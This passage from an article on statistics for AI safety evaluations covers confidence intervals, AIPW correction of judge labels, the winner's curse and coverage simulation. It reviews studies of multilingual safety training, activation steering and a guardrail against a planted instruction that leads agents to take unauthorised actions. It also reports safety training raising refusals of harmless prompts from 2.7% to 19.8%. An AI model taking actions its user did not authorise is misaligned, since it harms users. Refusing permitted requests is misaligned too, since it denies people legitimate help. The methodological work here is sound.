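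All three studies also measured the effect on legitimate use, which is a second target quantity. The multilingual training cut the harm rate of another model, Olmo 3 7B, from 21.5% to 2.9%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. Llama 3.1 70B was as accurate on 914 legitimate tool tasks with the shifted activations as without them. When the conflicting instruction was present, the agent achieved what the user had authorised in 47 of 70 runs with the guardrail and 38 without it, but the interval for that difference runs from −11 to 39 points.

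### What the intervals cover

Neuwinger and colleagues resampled whole source requests, keeping all the prompts made from one request together. Their intervals therefore show how much the harm rate would vary with another 200 requests in the same languages and with templates made the same way. They give an interval for each model's rate but not for the reduction. The two rates have standard errors of about 1.10 and 0.20 points, so the standard error of their difference is at most 1.30, whatever the correlation between them. The interval for the reduction of 13.9 points is therefore no wider than about 11.3 to 16.5. Subtracting the two rates within each bootstrap draw would have given the interval directly from the same data.

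These intervals don't account for the randomness of training, because each result comes from one training run. When the researchers lost one model's weights and retrained it, the new version scored within one point of the old one on the main tests. The intervals also don't account for differences between the test and other harmful requests. The training and test prompts came from different source requests but were made with the same template method. On MultiJail, a test made by other researchers, the training reduced Llama's average harm rate in languages other than English by 2.4 points, from 3.3% to 0.9%.

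The 800 responses in the PRISM study come from only 19 families of related scenarios, and Bonás and colleagues resampled the families. Their 10,000 bootstrap draws reduce simulation noise but add no scenarios. With 19 families, the usual small-sample correction and t multiplier would make the intervals about 10% wider.

Bonás and colleagues state that their intervals omit judge error and the uncertainty from selecting the intervention's layer and strength. Omitting the selection uncertainty does no harm when estimating how well this particular intervention works, because they chose the layer and strength on separate scenarios. It matters to someone who wants to repeat the whole method on a new model and might end up with a different layer or strength. The researchers had also seen results on the final scenarios in earlier rounds, so they acknowledge that the final test is not an independent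 replication.

Ahad and colleagues computed their interval by resampling the 14 tasks. Treating all the runs as independent would have given an interval of 10.7 to 32.2 points, little more than half as wide. Their interval is probably still too narrow for 14 clusters. Its width implies a standard error of about 10.2 points after the small-sample correction. Using the t multiplier for 14 clusters, 2.16, gives an interval of −0.6 to 43.5 points.

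The guardrail may well work, but the evidence is weaker than a fall from 17 to 2 unauthorised actions suggests. With five runs per task, the 17 actions could have come from as few as four tasks. If the guardrail did better on four tasks and worse on none, the exact test would give a p-value of 0.125. The evidence also covers only one fixed conflicting instruction, and a real attacker would try others.

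### Would AIPW with cross-fitting have helped?

In the first two studies, language models supplied all the harm labels, so the intervals are centred on the benefit as measured by the judge. Both teams checked how much the choice of judge mattered. Neuwinger and colleagues had other models rescore 5,000 responses, and Bonás and colleagues had two more judges assess all 952 responses from Llama 3.1 70B that contained a potentially unsafe call. The table gives the estimated reduction in percentage points.

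| Intervention and model | Original judge | Second judge | Third judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual training, Llama 3.1 8B | 13.7 | 10.7 | 17.0 |
| Multilingual training, Apertus 8B | 8.4 | 13.1 | 6.5 |
| Activation changes, Llama 3.1 70B | 35.2 | 38.6 | 12.4 |

Every judge's scores showed a reduction, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size is much less certain. In the last row, the third judge's estimate is far outside the published interval of 23.2 to 46.5, and the second and third judges disagreed on 59% of the responses. In the first two rows, the judges' estimates differ by more than the width of the sampling interval, although some of that difference is noise from rescoring only a sample.

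Human labels and AIPW would have helped the multilingual study most. Neuwinger and colleagues already had most of the design, since they sampled the 5,000 responses by category, took more of those that the judge had flagged, and weighted the results to match the full test. If trained raters had labelled a similar sample that included both models' responses to each chosen prompt, AIPW could have corrected for the judge's errors. All data from the same source request would have to go in the same fold.

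For the activation changes, only responses that contained a suitable tool call could count as unsafe. Raters could read all 952 of these, so an auxiliary model would have nothing to predict. AIPW would be useful if raters had time to read only some of them. Even then, it would not reduce the variation between the 19 families, which is the main source of the interval's width.

AIPW would not have helped the guardrail study. The test environment records whether the unauthorised action took effect, so no labels are missing, and every task ran both with and without the guardrail. The study needs more tasks. About 56 would halve the width of the interval.

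| | Multilingual training | Activation changes | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | Harm rate before and after, averaged over languages | Paired change in the share of unsafe tool calls | Paired change in the share of runs with the unauthorised action |
| Independent unit | 200 source requests (500 in a second test) | 19 scenario families | 14 tasks |
| Source of labels | One judge, with two others on a sample | One judge, with two others on some responses | Events in the test environment |
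| Selection | Final version of each model, not the best-scoring one | Settings chosen on separate scenarios, but test scenarios seen before | Comparison fixed in advance |
| Population | Harmful requests made from templates, in up to 60 languages | Harmful requests to an assistant with workplace tools, in five languages | Ordinary agent tasks with one planted instruction |

### Choosing the winner on the test prompts

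Suppose the developer in the running example trains ten versions of the protected model, measures all of them on the same prompts and releases the one with the largest estimated benefit. Suppose also that all ten have a true benefit of 0.110 and that each AIPW estimate has a standard error of 0.0132. Although each version's estimate is right on average, the largest of the ten is too high on average, because it is the one with the highest random error. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse.

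The estimates share prompts and the unprotected model's responses, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two is 0.5, the winner's estimate averages

0.110 + 1.54 × 0.0132 × √(1 − 0.5) = 0.124,

where 1.54 is the average of the largest of ten independent draws from a standard normal curve. The winner's usual 95% interval contains 0.110 only about 86% of the time. With uncorrelated errors, the average would be 0.130 and the coverage 78%.

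Cross-fitting does not prevent this, because the developer picks the winner using all the labels from all the folds.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect on real models. A language model proposed rewrites, and the system kept the one that scored best on a reused set of 8 to 256 items. The paper then scored that rewrite on 600 other items to measure how good it really was. Across nine settings, the winning scores were inflated by about as much as sampling noise alone would predict. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studied the same problem in rankings of language models and adjusted the winning scores for it.

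As a simple remedy, the developer can report intervals that hold for all ten versions at once. The Bonferroni method does this by dividing the permitted 5% error equally among the ten intervals, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.81 and widens the margin from ±0.026 to ±0.037. The winning version's true benefit is then inside its interval at least 95% of the time, but the estimate at the centre is still too high.

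The other remedy is to choose on one set of prompts and estimate on another, which also makes better use of the raters. Labelling the responses of ten versions and the unprotected model to 400 prompts takes 4,400 labels. The developer could instead use 2,200 labels to choose the winner on 200 prompts, and the other 2,200 to label the winner's and the unprotected model's responses to 1,100 new prompts. With 4,000 new prompts for the judge to label, the standard error would be about 0.0089 and the margin ±0.017, less than half of the Bonferroni margin. The estimate would also be unbiased. However, the developer is more likely to pick a version that is not the best when choosing on 200 prompts instead of 400.

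Developers who cannot get new prompts can use more refined methods. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), which deals with the winner's curse in benchmarks, cites work by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, who derive corrected estimates and intervals for the option that scored best. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) cites a method by Benjamini and Yekutieli for developers who report several of the versions they tested. A developer who reports the best two of ten would use 99% intervals, since 0.05 × 2/10 = 0.01. Under the method's conditions, the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value is then at most 5%.

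In the PRISM study, Bonás and colleagues planned 18 comparisons for their smaller models and reported Bonferroni intervals, which adjust for multiple comparisons, beside the ordinary ones. For one version of the intervention in Ministral 3 8B, the ordinary interval for the reduction was 0.8 to 10.1 points, while the adjusted interval was 0.0 to 11.6 points and no longer excluded zero.

The study's abstract also highlights a 22-point reduction in Arabic, which the researchers had not used to build the intervention. That figure comes from 11 scenarios in six families and has an unadjusted interval of 2.6 to 44.1. Another version of the intervention gave a 26-point reduction in Arabic, with an interval that included zero. The interval for the 22-point reduction would also include zero if it used the t multiplier for six clusters.

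Choosing a filter's threshold has the same effect. Suppose a developer sets the threshold just above the highest score among 100 harmless requests. The measured rate of wrongful blocking is then 0%. A new harmless request is equally likely to hold any rank among the 101 scores, so the expected rate of wrongful blocking for new requests is 1 in 101, or about 1%.

Ahad and colleagues avoided this choice in a separate part of their study by reporting results for every possible threshold and recommending none. At thresholds that flagged no harmless case, two versions of a guardrail score caught 25% and 37.5% of the unauthorised actions. The harmless cases came from 24 base scenarios, so a new scenario of the same kind would still have about a 4% chance of containing a flagged harmless case.

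### Checking coverage by simulation

A developer can test the whole procedure on data where the answer is known. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo, who develops the evalstats package, recommends doing this with simulations on realistic evaluation data. The developer needs an earlier test in which raters labelled every response.

1. Treat the fully labelled set as the population. Its average D is the known answer.
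2. Draw a new sample of prompts from it with replacement, taking whole clusters if prompts are related.
3. Hide the raters' labels with the same probabilities as in the real test, here for 90% of the prompts.
4. Rerun everything that used labels, including tuning, training, the split into folds and any choice between versions, and compute the interval.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a total of 1,000 times and count how often the interval contains the known answer.

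If the true coverage is 95%, the count will usually be between about 936 and 964, so a count of 941 would give the developer no reason for concern.

Step 2 is easy to forget. If the developer hides labels but keeps the same 4,000 prompts each time, the simulation leaves out the variation between samples of prompts, which the interval allows for. In the running example, a correct interval would then contain the answer about 97.4% of the time, and an interval that is slightly too narrow could still pass. Drawing with replacement creates copies of some prompts, so the developer must keep all copies of a prompt in the same fold.

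The check would detect the error from the judge that memorised its 400 labels. That judge's interval was centred on 0.146 when the answer was 0.110, so almost none of the 1,000 intervals would contain the answer. The check would also detect the winner's curse if the developer has full labels for all ten versions and chooses among them again each time.

For a fine-tuned judge with five folds, 1,000 repetitions require 5,000 training runs. Using 200 repetitions measures coverage only to within about three percentage points, but that is enough to find a serious fault. A developer with no fully labelled set can treat a stronger model's labels as the truth, as Landesberg and Narayan did.

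The simulation cannot reveal a fault that it reproduces. If raters consistently mistake a warning for safety, the known answer contains the same mistake. If the prompts come from 200 templates but the developer draws them one at a time, the simulation removes the dependence between prompts that share a template, and it shows coverage of about 95% for an interval whose real coverage is 84%. If the labelled set lacks a type of harm, every simulated sample will lack it too.

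The check also cannot show whether the judge will err differently on the next model, or whether real requests differ from those in the test. It is most useful for finding overfitting, programming errors, standard errors that are too small, and samples too small for the normal approximation.

### A model report

The developer in the running example could report the result like this:

> Safety training reduced the rate of harmful responses by an estimated 10.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.0 to 13.2; standard error 1.3). The estimate applies to requests like those in the test, with one response per request at the temperature users get. The old and new models answered the same 4,000 independently drawn prompts, with the same system prompt and filters. Trained raters, who did not know which model wrote which response, labelled both responses to a random 400 prompts and found harm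 in 80 responses from the old model and 36 from the new one. A language-model judge labelled all 8,000 responses. It wrongly flagged 10.3% of the old model's harmless responses and 3.0% of the new one's, so the estimate corrects its labels with AIPW, using five-fold cross-fitting. The raters' labels alone give 11.0 points (7.1 to 14.9), and the judge's uncorrected labels give 15.0. The developer tested one trained version and fixed the analysis in advance. In 1,000 simulated repetitions on an earlier, fully labelled test, 94.1% of the intervals contained the known answer. The interval does not account for rater errors, differences between the test prompts and real use, or changes in how people use the model. The test did not measure refusals of harmless requests.

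The report gives a 95% interval and labels it as one. Arawjo warns that many AI companies draw error bars that extend one standard error in each direction, often without a label. Such bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to treat them as nearly certain to contain it.

Any report of a safety benefit should state:

- the definition of harm, the two systems compared, the number of attempts per request and the population
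- the number of independent units and what they are, such as prompts, templates, tasks or users
- who or what supplied the reference labels, how many responses they labelled and found harmful, and how the evaluator chose those responses
- the judge's error rates on each system, and the estimate from the reference labels alone
- the estimator, the auxiliary models and what the folds kept together
- how many interventions, thresholds and outcomes the evaluator tried, and which choices came before the results
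- the estimate and its 95% interval, with any adjustment for multiple comparisons
- the sources of error that the interval leaves out.
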